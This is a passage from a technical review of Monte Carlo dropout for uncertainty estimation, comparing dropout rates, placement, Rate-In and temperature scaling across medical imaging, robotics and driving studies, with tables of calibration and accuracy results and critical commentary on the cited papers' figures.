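| PathMNIST | 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.41 |
| BloodMNIST | 0.97 | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.82 / 0.58 |

The differences on TissueMNIST are very large. At a constant dropout rate of 0.20, the network's accuracy was below the 12.5% expected from random guessing among the eight classes.

But a setting of 0.05 is the dropout rate for constant dropout and the permitted information loss for Rate-In. The researchers used the same numbers for both, so Rate-In may do better partly because it adds less noise. On PathMNIST, Rate-In at 0.20 and constant dropout at 0.10 had the same accuracy (0.75) and the same area under the accuracy-rejection curve (0.91), which is the average accuracy as the user rejects more and more of the most uncertain predictions. On TissueMNIST, Rate-In at 0.20 did worse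 on both measures than constant dropout at 0.05.

The accuracy-rejection curve also depends heavily on accuracy and doesn't measure calibration. The classification results therefore show that Rate-In preserves the network's accuracy, but not that the network's uncertainty matches its errors.

On images with artificial faults such as blur, air bubbles or changed contrast, Rate-In again kept more of the accuracy. At the 0.05 setting, its average accuracy on corrupted TissueMNIST images was 0.63, compared with 0.51 for the best alternative and 0.65 without dropout. The gap between Rate-In and the best alternative was smaller on PathMNIST (0.52 against 0.49), and on BloodMNIST both reached 0.77. On blood cells with reduced contrast, however, constant dropout was more accurate than Rate-In (0.94 against 0.91).

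### Calibration on prostate and liver scans

Zeevi and colleagues added dropout to trained nnU-Net segmentation networks after every encoder and decoder step except the output. Their appendix reports a calibration error that they call ECE, but it is a UCE because it compares uncertainty with the error rate. The table gives this error, multiplied by 1,000, for the transitional zone, the inner part of the prostate.

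| Method | Setting 0.01 | Setting 0.05 | Setting 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate-In | 3.97 | 4.03 | 4.86 |
| Constant rate | 4.25 | 6.60 | 10.73 |
| Rate falling to zero over the passes | 4.30 | 6.15 | 9.64 |
| Higher rate in layers with more varied activations | 4.13 | 4.55 | 5.76 |

In the paper's main comparison, Rate-In's error is 0.00486, 55% lower than the 0.01073 for constant dropout. The paper uses constant dropout because that baseline had the highest average Dice coefficient, not for its calibration. Rate-In's error is only 16% lower than that of the activation-based rule in the last row, which also sets a separate rate for each layer and input but needs no search.

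The advantage nearly disappears when every method uses its own best setting. In the transitional zone, the lowest errors are 3.97 for Rate-In, 4.13 for the activation-based rule and 4.25 for a constant rate. In the outer part of the prostate they are 4.26, 4.40 and 4.40, and for liver tumours 1.78, 1.80 and 1.80. Someone who tunes a constant rate on validation data may therefore get almost the same calibration. Rate-In's clearest benefit in these tests is that a poorly chosen setting does less harm.

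They also measured how strongly uncertainty concentrates at the edges of a structure. The score is the mean uncertainty in a band five pixels wide around the edge, divided by the sum of that mean and the mean inside the structure. A score of 0.5 means the edge and interior are equally uncertain. In the transitional zone at the 0.10 setting, Rate-In scored 0.80 and constant dropout scored 0.57.

For liver tumours, the activation-based rule did better at the higher settings, scoring 0.55 against Rate-In's 0.53 at 0.05 and 0.53 against 0.48 at 0.10. The 0.48 means that Rate-In made the inside of the tumour more uncertain than its edge. Rate-In's Dice coefficient there also fell by 2.6%, against 1.7% for the activation-based rule. A high edge score doesn't prove that the uncertainty is good, though, because the score doesn't depend on where the errors are.

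The decoder was more sensitive to dropout than the encoder. As the rate rose from 0.05 to 0.20, the decoder layers lost about 40% of their information, while the encoder layers changed less. Zeevi and colleagues suggest that fewer layers remain after the decoder to compensate for the noise, and that the uniformly dark background of MRI scans reduces the effect in early layers. Rate-In therefore gives the decoder lower rates. This agrees with the tests on liver tumours and vehicle sensors, where earlier layers worked better with higher rates. But in three classifiers of ordinary photographs, the early layers lost about half of their information at rates between 0.05 and 0.15.

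On a desktop graphics card, Rate-In took less than a second to choose the rates for each small image, but an average of 10 to 36 seconds for each segmentation case and 96 seconds for the slowest. That is fast enough for a radiologist but too slow for a moving robot. The researchers propose computing typical rates in advance on a validation set, which would remove the delay but also most of the adaptation to each input.

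### Does equal information loss mean calibrated uncertainty?

Someone still has to choose the threshold. Zeevi and colleagues recommend an information loss below 10%, based on their experiments, and note that the threshold may need checking for each task. One threshold for all layers is easier to tune than a separate rate for each, but it is not inherently tied to the size of the errors.

Rate-In uses only the scans, so if two clinics send identical scans to the same network, it produces the same spread for both. If one clinic's reference measurements are three times as noisy as the other's, that spread can match the errors in at most one clinic. For given weights, the spread doesn't depend on the amount of training data either, so Osband's objection to fixed rates also applies to Rate-In.

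In the synthetic regression test, the intervals appear better on a misleading score, which divides their width by their coverage and treats a lower ratio as better. An interval of width 1 with 95% coverage scores 1.05. Halving the width reduces the coverage to about 67% and improves the score to 0.75, although the interval is far too narrow. Rate-In's intervals also stayed narrow and stable as the researchers added noise to the data, whereas calibrated intervals for the measured values would have widened.

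The result also depends on how information is measured. Zeevi and colleagues tried a second measure, the structural similarity index, which compares local patterns in the feature maps before and after dropout. At the 0.10 setting, switching to this measure raised the calibration error in the transitional zone from 0.00486 to 0.00672, but improved the edge score for liver tumours from 0.48 to 0.55. The amount of noise that a permitted loss of 10% allows therefore depends on the measure. The user needs labelled data to check whether the resulting uncertainty is the right size, and could also use that data to fit a scale factor.

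### Rescaling the finished uncertainty

The factor C works for any network with numerical outputs, including one trained with dropout. *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* (2021) found that Monte Carlo dropout systematically underestimated the uncertainty on several medical datasets, and that a single factor corrected this without changing the predictions. If the errors are normally distributed, fitting C on N independent labelled cases gives it a relative error of about √(2/N), which is 32% for 20 cases and 10% for 200. Pixels from the same image aren't independent, so the pixels in a few scans don't count as thousands of cases.

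For class probabilities, the usual correction is temperature scaling. It divides the network's raw class scores by one number, the temperature, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2019), in *Well-calibrated Model Uncertainty with Temperature Scaling for Dropout Variational Inference*, extended this to dropout by applying it in every pass:

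$$\bar{\mathbf p}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{softmax}\left(\frac{\mathbf f_t}{\theta}\right),$$

where $\mathbf f_t$ is the list of class scores in pass t and θ is the temperature. They chose θ to minimise the NLL on 5,000 held-out images with dropout on. The networks had dropout at a rate of 0.5 before the last layer only, and the researchers ran 25 passes. The same paper introduced UCE. The table shows errors in percent before and after temperature scaling.

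| Network and images | ECE, dropout off | ECE, dropout average | UCE, dropout average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8.95 → 1.40 | 8.41 → 0.47 | 7.60 → 5.27 |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-100 | 29.63 → 3.50 | 24.62 → 1.92 | 30.33 → 2.41 |
| DenseNet-169, CIFAR-100 | 30.62 → 6.10 | 23.98 → 2.89 | 29.62 → 2.69 |

The temperature reduced ECE much more than dropout did. For ResNet-101, dropout alone reduced ECE from 29.63% to 24.62%, while the temperature alone reduced it to 3.50%. Using both gave the best result. *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference* (2020) later applied the method to networks with random noise between all layers, at a rate of 0.2.

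For ResNet-18, the UCE stayed above 5% after scaling, although the ECE fell below 0.5%. This UCE uses entropy divided by its maximum as the score, so it has the scale problem described earlier.

### Fitting the temperature to the right prediction

A temperature that suits the network with dropout off may not suit the average over the dropout passes. Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, used a vision transformer and a ResNet-50 to classify brain MRI images as one of three kinds of tumour or no tumour. Both networks had dropout at a rate of 0.3 in two places near the output. With dropout off, a single temperature reduced the ECE from about 0.066 to 0.020 for the transformer and from 0.072 to 0.016 for the ResNet-50.

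The average temperature was 0.62, which raised the confidence of networks that had been underconfident. Sharma links this underconfidence to label smoothing, a training technique that sets the target for the correct class slightly below 1.

But this temperature corrected only the full network. The study did not rescale the average of 20 dropout passes, which had an ECE of 0.070 for the transformer and 0.074 for ResNet-50. Sharma writes that either averaging or a temperature restores calibration, but averaging made the ECE slightly worse.

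The study then uses the entropy of this uncorrected average to decide which images a radiologist should check. The entropy still works well for this because the decision depends only on how the images rank by uncertainty. Setting aside the most uncertain 5% of images raised the accuracy on the rest from about 0.96 to 0.98, so that 5% contained about half of all the errors. However, the dataset had no patient identifiers, so images of the same patient may have been in both the training and test sets, which would make all these results look better than they are.

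Averaging dropout passes can also improve ranking while worsening calibration. In *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026), averaging 20 dropout passes instead of using one raised the AUROC for telling real from fake from 0.987 to 0.994, but raised the ECE from 0.090 to 0.139. A temperature fitted to a single pass would not account for this change.

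### Post-hoc correction compared with dropout

*Post Training Uncertainty Calibration of Deep Networks For Medical Image Segmentation* compared several corrections with Monte Carlo dropout on brain tumours (285 patients from BraTS 2018) and strokes (94 cases from ISLES 2018). Platt scaling multiplies the raw score by one number and adds another. Another method retrains only the last layer with cross-entropy loss. The researchers placed dropout either in the decoder or around the centre of the network, retrained the later layers and averaged 20 passes. The table gives the mean ECE per patient, in percent, for networks first trained with cross-entropy or with a Dice-based loss.

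| Correction | BraTS, cross-entropy | BraTS, Dice loss | ISLES, cross-entropy | ISLES, Dice loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 1.246 | 1.087 | 4.173 | 2.248 |
| Retraining the last layer | 1.269 | 1.028 | 1.808 | 2.191 |
| Dropout in the decoder | 1.231 | 1.247 | 1.711 | 2.312 |
| Dropout at the centre | 1.180 | 1.308 | 1.694 | 2.305 |

Dropout at the centre had the lowest ECE in the table for networks trained with cross-entropy, and retraining the last layer had the lowest for those trained with the Dice loss. Dropout was therefore worth its extra computation only for the networks trained with cross-entropy. The comparison slightly favours dropout, because the researchers tried three learning rates for each dropout network and reported the best.

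Platt scaling gave a Dice coefficient of only 0.200 on the stroke network trained with cross-entropy, whereas retraining the last layer gave 0.467. Platt scaling adds a constant that can move probabilities across the 0.5 threshold and so change the segmentation. Temperature scaling adds no constant, and with two classes it can't change the label when applied to a single prediction.

The corrections improved average calibration, but calibration still varied about as much between patients. Predictions remained underconfident for some patients and overconfident for others because, as with moving dropout, a correction that is the same for every patient can't fix both errors.

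### Size and ranking

A small example shows what rescaling by a single factor can and can't correct. Suppose a robot measures four distances, with typical errors of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 metres. Two dropout placements give different spreads for these measurements.

| | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error (m) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Late dropout: spread (m) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
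| Late dropout: after scaling (m) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Early dropout: spread (m) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Early dropout: after scaling (m) | 1.73 | 1.30 | 0.87 | 0.43 |

With late dropout, every spread is half of what it should be. C is 4, so every standard deviation doubles and matches perfectly. With early dropout, the spreads are in the wrong order. C is about 18.8, so every standard deviation grows by a factor of 4.3. The first is then almost nine times too large and the last about half as large as it should be, so the robot would still give the most weight to its worst measurement.

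Tuning the dropout rate after training gains little in some networks if the user is going to fit a scale factor anyway. With fixed weights and dropout only before the last linear layer, setting the scale factor C to 4 has the same effect on the variances as raising the rate from 0.2 to 0.5, but it needs no further passes and doesn't change the averaged prediction. The same is approximately true when many layers share one low rate, as in the crowd-counting tests.

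A single scaling factor can't replace tuning if tuning would change the variance by different proportions for different inputs. For example, raising the encoder's dropout rate and lowering the decoder's gives more weight to the encoder's part of the variance, which may be large for different pixels than the decoder's part. Moving dropout to other layers, changing the type of mask, retraining at a new rate, or raising an injected rate so far that the small-noise formula no longer holds can also change how pixels rank by uncertainty.

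For class probabilities, the ranking stays exactly the same if there are two classes and the user applies the temperature to the averaged probability. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, the error-detection AUROC of Monte Carlo dropout was 0.722 both before and after temperature scaling. The ECE rose from 0.035 to 0.043. It was low to begin with, and the researchers fitted the temperature of 1.20 on only four images, by minimising a likelihood loss and not the ECE itself. (Another passage in the paper gives the ECE as 0.038 both before and after.)

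Applying the temperature in each pass, as Laves and colleagues did, can change the ranking slightly and can even change a pixel's label. Suppose three passes give a pixel tumour probabilities of 0.98, 0.27 and 0.27. Their average is 0.51, so the pixel is labelled as tumour. A temperature of 0.5 changes the three values to nearly 1.00, 0.12 and 0.12. The average falls to 0.41, so the pixel is no longer labelled as tumour.

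Temperature scaling after training seems to change the ranking of inputs by uncertainty only slightly in practice. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026), a study of text classification, applied a temperature to each ensemble member before averaging. In all 24 runs, the rank correlation between values before and after scaling was above 0.97 for confidence and above 0.94 for entropy.

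With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change even a single prediction's place in the confidence ranking. For example, an image with class probabilities of 0.60, 0.40 and 0 has a more confident prediction than one with 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225. Scaling with a temperature of 0.5 reverses their order, changing the top probabilities to 0.69 and 0.75 respectively.

Temperature scaling also can't create disagreement between passes that agree. The four passes for pixel B in the first section all gave a probability of 0.70. They stay equal at any temperature, so the mutual information stays zero. If dropout is placed where it doesn't change the predictions for an unfamiliar object, rescaling won't reveal that object.

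A correction needs more information than the uncertainty value itself to improve the ranking. The study of BraTS and ISLES also tested adding a small layer that adjusts each pixel's score using its neighbours. On the brain tumours, this layer gave an ECE of 1.224% for cross-entropy and 1.067% for the Dice loss, only slightly better than Platt scaling.

Gharoun and colleagues treat likely errors differently from other predictions. They compare each new image with held-out images that have similar features in the network to judge whether the prediction is probably right. They calibrate the probably correct predictions in the usual way and push the others towards equal probabilities for all classes. On two sets of small photographs, this produced fewer confident errors and kept the ECE competitive with standard methods. Unlike a single scale factor, the method can move a wrong prediction up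 the list for review, but only if the comparison identifies it as doubtful.

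## How well do dropout settings work in robots and vehicles?

Robotics studies usually choose dropout settings for accuracy or speed, and few check whether the spread between passes matches the errors. *Deep Network Uncertainty Maps for Indoor Navigation* (Verdoja, Lundell and Kyrki, 2018) did check, and also tested the uncertainty estimates in a simulated robot's path planning. The planned paths hit obstacles more often with dropout's uncertainty than with no uncertainty estimate.

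### Obstacle distances from a laser scan

Many indoor robots find obstacles with a laser that scans a single horizontal plane. The beam passes through glass and under table tops, so it can miss the nearest thing the robot could hit and measure a longer distance. Verdoja and colleagues used a network that takes the scan and predicts the distance to the nearest obstacle in 128 directions. To estimate its uncertainty, they trained a version with dropout at a rate of 0.5 after every convolution and ran 50 passes per scan.

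For comparison, they kept the original network and trained a second one to predict the size of its errors. The second network takes the scan and the predicted distances and outputs the width of an error distribution for each direction. One version assumes a Gaussian distribution and the other a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails and so allows for many small errors and a few very large ones. They trained on 39,508 scans from two floors of a university building and tested on new recordings from the same floors.

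The table gives the average log-likelihood, which is the NLL with its sign reversed, so higher is better. The last column comes from a simulation of the second floor, in which a robot planned 400 paths between 15 goal points. The researchers counted the paths that ran into an obstacle.

| Source of uncertainty | Log-likelihood, second floor | Log-likelihood, third floor | Colliding paths |
|---|---|---|---|
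| None (ordinary laser map) | – | – | 23 |
| Dropout | −2.55 | −4.63 | 76 |
| Trained network, Gaussian | −1.42 | 1.48 | 71 |
| Trained network, Laplace | 1.65 | 3.25 | 0 |

Verdoja and colleagues conclude that dropout can't work here because it assumes Gaussian errors. Their results only partly support this. On the second floor, most of the gap between dropout and the best method comes from switching to a Laplace distribution. On the third floor, however, dropout is 7.88 points behind the best method and 6.11 behind the other Gaussian method, so the problem there was mainly dropout's estimates. Dropout also doesn't require a Gaussian, since the variance between passes could set the width of a Laplace distribution just as well.

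The test also put dropout at a disadvantage because log-likelihood measures how well the predicted uncertainty fits the whole error, and the spread between passes leaves out noise in the data. The researchers neither added a noise term nor fitted a scale factor, whereas the second network learned directly from the errors. The study tried only one dropout rate and one placement, so it doesn't show how much tuning would have helped.

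### Why uncertainty that grows with distance misleads a planner

Dropout's uncertainty rose strongly with the predicted distance, as the variance formula for a one-layer network would suggest, while the trained network's uncertainty did not. Multiplying dropout's uncertainty by a scale factor can't remove this link with distance, because it changes the uncertainty of near and far predictions by the same proportion.

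The link affects the robot's map, which divides the floor into cells and gives each one a probability of being occupied. A distance prediction lowers that probability in front of the predicted obstacle and raises it behind the obstacle's surface, and greater uncertainty makes the change more gradual. Suppose the standard deviation is 5% of the distance and the change extends four standard deviations on either side of the surface. For a wall at 10 metres, the change starts at 8 metres, so 2 metres of free floor look possibly occupied. For an obstacle at 1 metre, it starts at 0.8 metres. If the network places a table at 1 metre but its edge is at 0.7 metres, the map shows the edge as free space.

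Verdoja and colleagues found that the dropout map showed high uncertainty in cells that were clearly free, including some that the robot had driven through. The map also failed to mark tables and windows as occupied. A planner that avoids uncertain cells may then leave the open floor and take a route through the edge of a table.

Distance can't be the main cause of the collisions, though, because the Gaussian version of the trained network had no such link and still produced 71 colliding paths. Dropout produced 76, and the difference could be due to chance. Verdoja and colleagues blame overconfidence in both Gaussian models. The Laplace version's perfect result also calls for some caution, because many of the 400 paths must have repeated earlier ones. Fifteen goal points allow only 210 combinations of start and destination.

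### Camera relocalisation

Relocalisation means working out a camera's position and direction from a photograph. In *Modelling Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Camera Relocalization*, Kendall and Cipolla (2015) used a dropout rate of 0.5 because it was standard, and tested different placements but no other rates. Dropout after every convolution made the position estimates about 10% worse. The best results came from dropout only near the output, in front of layers that started from random weights.

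The earlier layers came from a network trained without dropout on a large collection of photographs. Kendall and Cipolla suspect that the units in these layers depended on one another too much to work when some were dropped. If so, the result is stronger evidence about adding dropout to pretrained layers than about early dropout in general.

The spread correlated strongly with the error within each scene, but the ratio between them varied considerably between scenes. Kendall and Cipolla therefore converted each uncertainty to a percentile within its scene. They also used the percentiles to recognise places, by running each image through every scene's network and choosing the scene whose network was least uncertain. This picked the right scene about 78% of the time among four outdoor scenes and 52% among seven indoor ones. A percentile shows whether an estimate is unusually uncertain for its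 scene, but not how many metres off it may be.

### Object detection and instance segmentation

An object detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class and a confidence. Its dropout passes can return different numbers of boxes, so a program has to decide which boxes belong to the same object before it can compute how much they vary.

This grouping step can matter more than the dropout rate. Heidecker, El-Khateeb and Sick (2023), in *Sampling-based Uncertainty Estimation for an Instance Segmentation Network*, added dropout to Mask R-CNN, which draws a box and an outline for each object, and made 100 passes per image. Mean average precision, which is higher when a network finds more of the objects and adds fewer false ones, was 50.1% for boxes at a dropout rate of 0.2, 48.9% at 0.5 and 48.6% with a mixture of the two. Changing the grouping method at a rate of 0.5 lowered it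 from 48.9% to 46.3%, about twice the difference between the two rates. The paper reports calibration errors before and after temperature scaling but not for each dropout rate, so the comparison shows only that accuracy was higher at 0.2.

Calibration is also harder to define for boxes. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) uses two versions of ECE for three-dimensional detection in driving. The first compares confidence with the share of boxes whose centre lies within 2 metres of a real object. The second gives a match less credit the farther off its centre is. If ten boxes each have a confidence of 0.8, and eight of them match an object but are 1 metre off, the first version gives an error of zero. The second gives each match half credit, so the average credit is 0.4 and the error is the remaining 0.4. Neither version counts objects that the detector missed completely,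 because they have no box to score.

Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) ran the broadest recent test of dropout settings in detectors, reported in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*. Using COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, they varied the dropout rate from 0.01 to 0.25, the number of passes from 5 to 20, and where they placed dropout. The table compares dropout in the earlier and later halves of the layers they modified. The ranking score is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, where higher is better.

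| Detector | ECE, early | ECE, late | Ranking, early | Ranking, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.223 | 0.234 | 0.683 | 0.675 |
| YOLOv8x | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.757 | 0.781 |
| RT-DETRx | 0.109 | 0.077 | 0.731 | 0.818 |

Late dropout was clearly better in RT-DETRx, early dropout was slightly better in Faster R-CNN, and in YOLOv8x the better position depended on the measure. These comparisons use averages over all settings that reached a minimum accuracy and ranking score, so the early and late figures may cover different mixtures of dropout rates, which could by itself explain the small differences.

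For each of the three detectors, Müller and colleagues also picked the setting that best balanced accuracy and ranking, without considering calibration. The chosen dropout rate was 0.20 in every case. The balance depended most on the confidence threshold for keeping boxes. They also found that YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx needed long retraining with dropout on. With little retraining, these networks tolerated rates of only about 0.01, much like the crowd-counting networks with injected dropout.

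### Stochastic depth for real-time segmentation

Stochastic depth drops whole blocks of layers, like the block masks that Zhang and colleagues tested. For a block with input x and result F(x), the output is

$$y = \text{ReLU}\big(b\,F(x)+x\big),$$

where ReLU is the rectified linear unit and b is 0 with the chosen drop probability and 1 otherwise. As in Monte Carlo dropout, b stays random at prediction time.

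Yao, Hadjivelichkov and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Calibration and Performance*, tested this in a small encoder-decoder network for robots, using the CamVid road scenes also used for Bayesian SegNet. The drop probability was highest in the deepest layers and fell to zero in the shallowest. The table gives this highest probability and the results for the average of 10 passes. The network without either method had an overlap of 66.90% and an ECE of 2.71.

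| Highest drop probability | Overlap, dropout | ECE, dropout | Overlap, stochastic depth | ECE, stochastic depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66.59% | 1.60 | 66.97% | 1.87 |
| 0.3 | 64.34% | 0.70 | 66.97% | 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 62.07% | 0.17 | 66.00% | 1.17 |

Dropout reached a much lower ECE but lowered accuracy. Stochastic depth at 0.3 more than halved the ECE without reducing the overlap. Linear interpolation between the first two dropout results gives an overlap of about 65.7% at an ECE of 1.23. Stochastic depth's overlap was roughly one point higher at the same ECE.

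Using both methods together at 0.3 gave an ECE of 0.27. Yao and colleagues present this as the lowest in their main paper, but their supplement lists 0.17 for dropout alone at 0.5. The combination's ECE rose again to 1.10 at 0.5, perhaps because so much noise made the averaged predictions underconfident.

The calibration figures are flawed, since the maximum calibration error is smaller than the ECE for every network in the study. The ECE is a weighted average of the bins' calibration gaps, so it can't exceed the largest gap. The researchers may have weighted each gap by its bin's size before taking the maximum. The ranking of the settings may still hold, but the values can't be safely compared with those of other studies. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that all the networks were also undertrained, which may change how much dropout reduces accuracy.

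The advantage of stochastic depth is less certain in the detectors. Müller and colleagues report an ECE of 0.035 for stochastic depth in YOLOv8x and 0.060 for dropout, but the two chosen settings also differed in layers, rates and confidence limits. When both methods were used in the earlier half of the layers, the average ECE was 0.048 for stochastic depth and 0.056 for dropout. In the later half, the averages were 0.060 for stochastic depth and 0.059 for dropout. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore come from the other settings.

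### Running time limits placement and passes

Late dropout saves time because the layers before it run only once. Suppose the early part of the network takes 40 ms and the late part 2 ms. Twenty passes in sequence then take 40 + 20 × 2 = 80 ms. With dropout near the input, the whole network has to run 20 times, which takes 20 × 42 = 840 ms. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.1 metres in 80 ms and 11.7 metres in 840 ms.

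Dropout is often rejected because repeated passes take too long. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) judged 10 to 50 passes infeasible for critical real-time systems, and *ELLIPSE* (2026), which predicts waypoints for robots, uses a single-pass method for the same reason. Placing dropout late in the network can reduce the added time because fewer layers need repeating. Kendall and Cipolla repeated only the last two layers, in parallel on a graphics card. A single prediction took 5 ms, 40 passes took 5.4 ms and 128 took 6 ms.

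Yao and colleagues had dropout through most of their network and so had to repeat nearly all of it. These are their results at a dropout rate of 0.1:

| Passes | Time per image | Memory | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, dropout off | 11.4 ms | 189 MB | 2.46 |
| 4 | 36.1 ms | 711 MB | 1.72 |
| 8 | 61.5 ms | 1.39 GB | 1.66 |
| 32 | 215.5 ms | 5.54 GB | 1.52 |

Four passes were enough to slow the network to below 30 images per second. Stochastic depth can skip blocks but was hardly faster, at 33.7 ms per image. Four passes achieved nearly 80% of the reduction in ECE that 32 passes did, but this applies only to the averaged probability. By the earlier formula, a variance estimated from four passes has a relative error of about 82%, so a robot that relies on the variance needs many more passes.

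Memory can limit the number of forward passes before time does. In *Mind the Gap!* (2021), a small self-driving car ran 16 passes as one batch at about 20 images per second, while the simulated version used 64. *Uncertainty-Aware Online Extrinsic Calibration*, which aligns a vehicle's camera with its other sensors, found that the number of passes affected the quality of its intervals more than the dropout rate did, though gains were smaller beyond 25 passes. The smallest dropout rate that gave consistent results worked best.

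Some driving systems use dropout in only a very small part of the network. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests this approach as a baseline in UniAD, a network that turns camera images into a driving plan. The researchers added dropout at a rate of 0.1 to only the planning part of the published network, without retraining, and ran that part four extra times.

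Despite this saving, late dropout can't reveal what the earlier layers have missed, and ordinary tests may not expose this weakness. In the UniAD example, if the camera layers miss a cyclist, every pass produces a plan that ignores the cyclist, and the plans may be very similar. The results for YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx suggest that late dropout need not harm the ranking on familiar kinds of images, but they don't cover objects that the early layers fail to represent. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of methods for AI safety, describes last-layer dropout as common practice and warns that dropout in general can leave false predictions overconfident.

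*Single Shot MC Dropout Approximation* (2020) also saves time, by replacing sampling with a single run that calculates how the mean and variance change from layer to layer. Its results closely matched those of dropout sampling, and it was faster by a factor roughly equal to the number of sampling passes, but it did not yet cover convolutional networks. Like running more passes, it removes only the sampling noise.

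### How a robot acts on the number

A planner can subtract a safety margin from each predicted distance. Suppose a robot brakes at 2 m/s² and treats the predicted distance minus two standard deviations as the space it has to stop in. Its highest safe speed is

$$v=\sqrt{2\times 2\times(\bar y-2s)}.$$

With an obstacle at 5 metres, the robot may drive at up to 4 m/s if the standard deviation is 0.5 metres, but only 2 m/s if it is 2 metres. A standard deviation that understates the real errors therefore lets the robot drive too fast.

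The uncertainty also has to be high in the right places. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) shows this with a method other than dropout. The robot slowed down where uncertainty was high and reached all its goals without a collision. When the researchers removed the image information from the uncertainty estimate, the robot drove equally slowly in familiar and unfamiliar areas.

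A fallback rule is simpler, since it only compares the uncertainty with a threshold. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, recorded the uncertainty during normal driving in a simulator and set the threshold from those values. When the uncertainty exceeds it, the car should hand over to a human or start another safety measure. They put dropout between all layers of a steering network and compared this method with ensembles. Both methods predicted many failures several seconds ahead, and the ensembles caught most failures without a false alarm.

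*Entropy-guided Confidence Evaluation for Semantic Segmentation of Marine Debris* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an entropy threshold for underwater robots that collect litter. The robot could act at once if entropy were below the threshold, but would otherwise look again or ask a person instead of grasping the object. This rule is risky because, in the paper's own results, rope had low entropy even though the network often segmented it wrongly.

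The entropy values are also hard to believe. They lie between about 3.00 and 3.09, and with natural logarithms the maximum for 22 classes is 3.09. An average entropy of 3.00 means that the most likely class has an average probability of at most 0.16, yet the network segments bottles with an overlap of 95%. Either the network is extremely underconfident or the calculation is wrong. Jeon and colleagues don't give the dropout rate, so another team couldn't reproduce the entropy scale for such a threshold.

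A threshold set at one dropout rate generally fails at another because the rate changes the scale of the standard deviations. With fixed weights and dropout only before the last linear layer, raising the rate from 0.2 to 0.5 doubles every standard deviation. Suppose that at a rate of 0.2, standard deviations in normal driving are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.5 metres. If the car stops whenever the standard deviation exceeds 0.48 metres, it stops for 5% of images. At a rate of 0.5, the same images have standard deviations between 0.2 and 1.0 metres, and the car stops for 65% of them. If the team sets the threshold at a rate of 0.5 and later lowers the rate to 0.2, the car never stops in normal driving, but it also no longer stops in many dangerous situations.

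In this example, recomputing the threshold from normal driving would solve the problem. With dropout in several layers, or after retraining, the team must also recheck whether the alarms coincide with errors. Calibration may not improve or worsen consistently as the spread grows. In *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks*, raising the dropout rate at prediction time from 0 to 0.5 increased the variance in both networks tested, but the ECE did not rise or fall steadily.

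Changing the number of passes can also change how often an alarm goes off falsely. Suppose the true standard deviation is always 0.3 metres, the outputs are normally distributed and the alarm goes off when the standard deviation estimated from the passes reaches 0.45 metres. Chance alone then triggers the alarm on about one image in 700 with 20 passes, but on 8% of images with four, which is more than one false alarm per second at 20 images per second. A team that reduces the number of passes to save time therefore needs to set the threshold again, even if the dropout rate stays the same.

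## Does a setting tuned on one dataset hold when conditions change?

A dropout rate or threshold that works on one set of validation images can stop working once the network is in use, because the new images may differ from the validation images. Researchers call this distribution shift. It happens when a hospital replaces its scanner, a patient has a rare anatomy, or a car whose network was trained on clear days drives into fog. How often each class appears can also change. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) includes tests on chest X-rays and retinal images in which the scanner, the patient population and the prevalence of disease (the share of patients who have it) all change.

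### Why the spread may not follow the errors

With dropout only before the last linear layer, the output variance is p/(1 − p) times a sum that depends on the input. Tuning the dropout rate p sets the first factor so that the spread matches the errors on familiar images. On unfamiliar images, only the sum can change. It grows only if the output depends more strongly on the features that the masks remove, but errors can grow for other reasons.

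Fog could even reduce the spread of a network's predictions across dropout samples. Take a network that predicts distances at a dropout rate of 0.2, with a typical error of 0.3 metres and a matching standard deviation. If fog halves the outputs of all units before the last layer, the standard deviation falls to 0.15 metres. If the typical error also triples to 0.9 metres, the standard deviation is six times too small. Correcting this by changing only the dropout rate would require 36 times the variance, and so a rate of 0.9. The standard deviation on clear days would then be six times too large.

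The spread of class probabilities can nearly vanish on very unfamiliar inputs, as it did on the synthetic data in *Calibrated and uncertain?*. Most training points lay within 30 units of the centre, and the spread was close to zero both at 80 to 120 units and at 700 to 1,000. Choosing a dropout rate of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 made little difference, except in the smallest networks, which were also less accurate. An ensemble of 20 separately trained networks usually failed in the same way. A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions return to a default away from the data, gave probabilities near 0.5 with high uncertainty.

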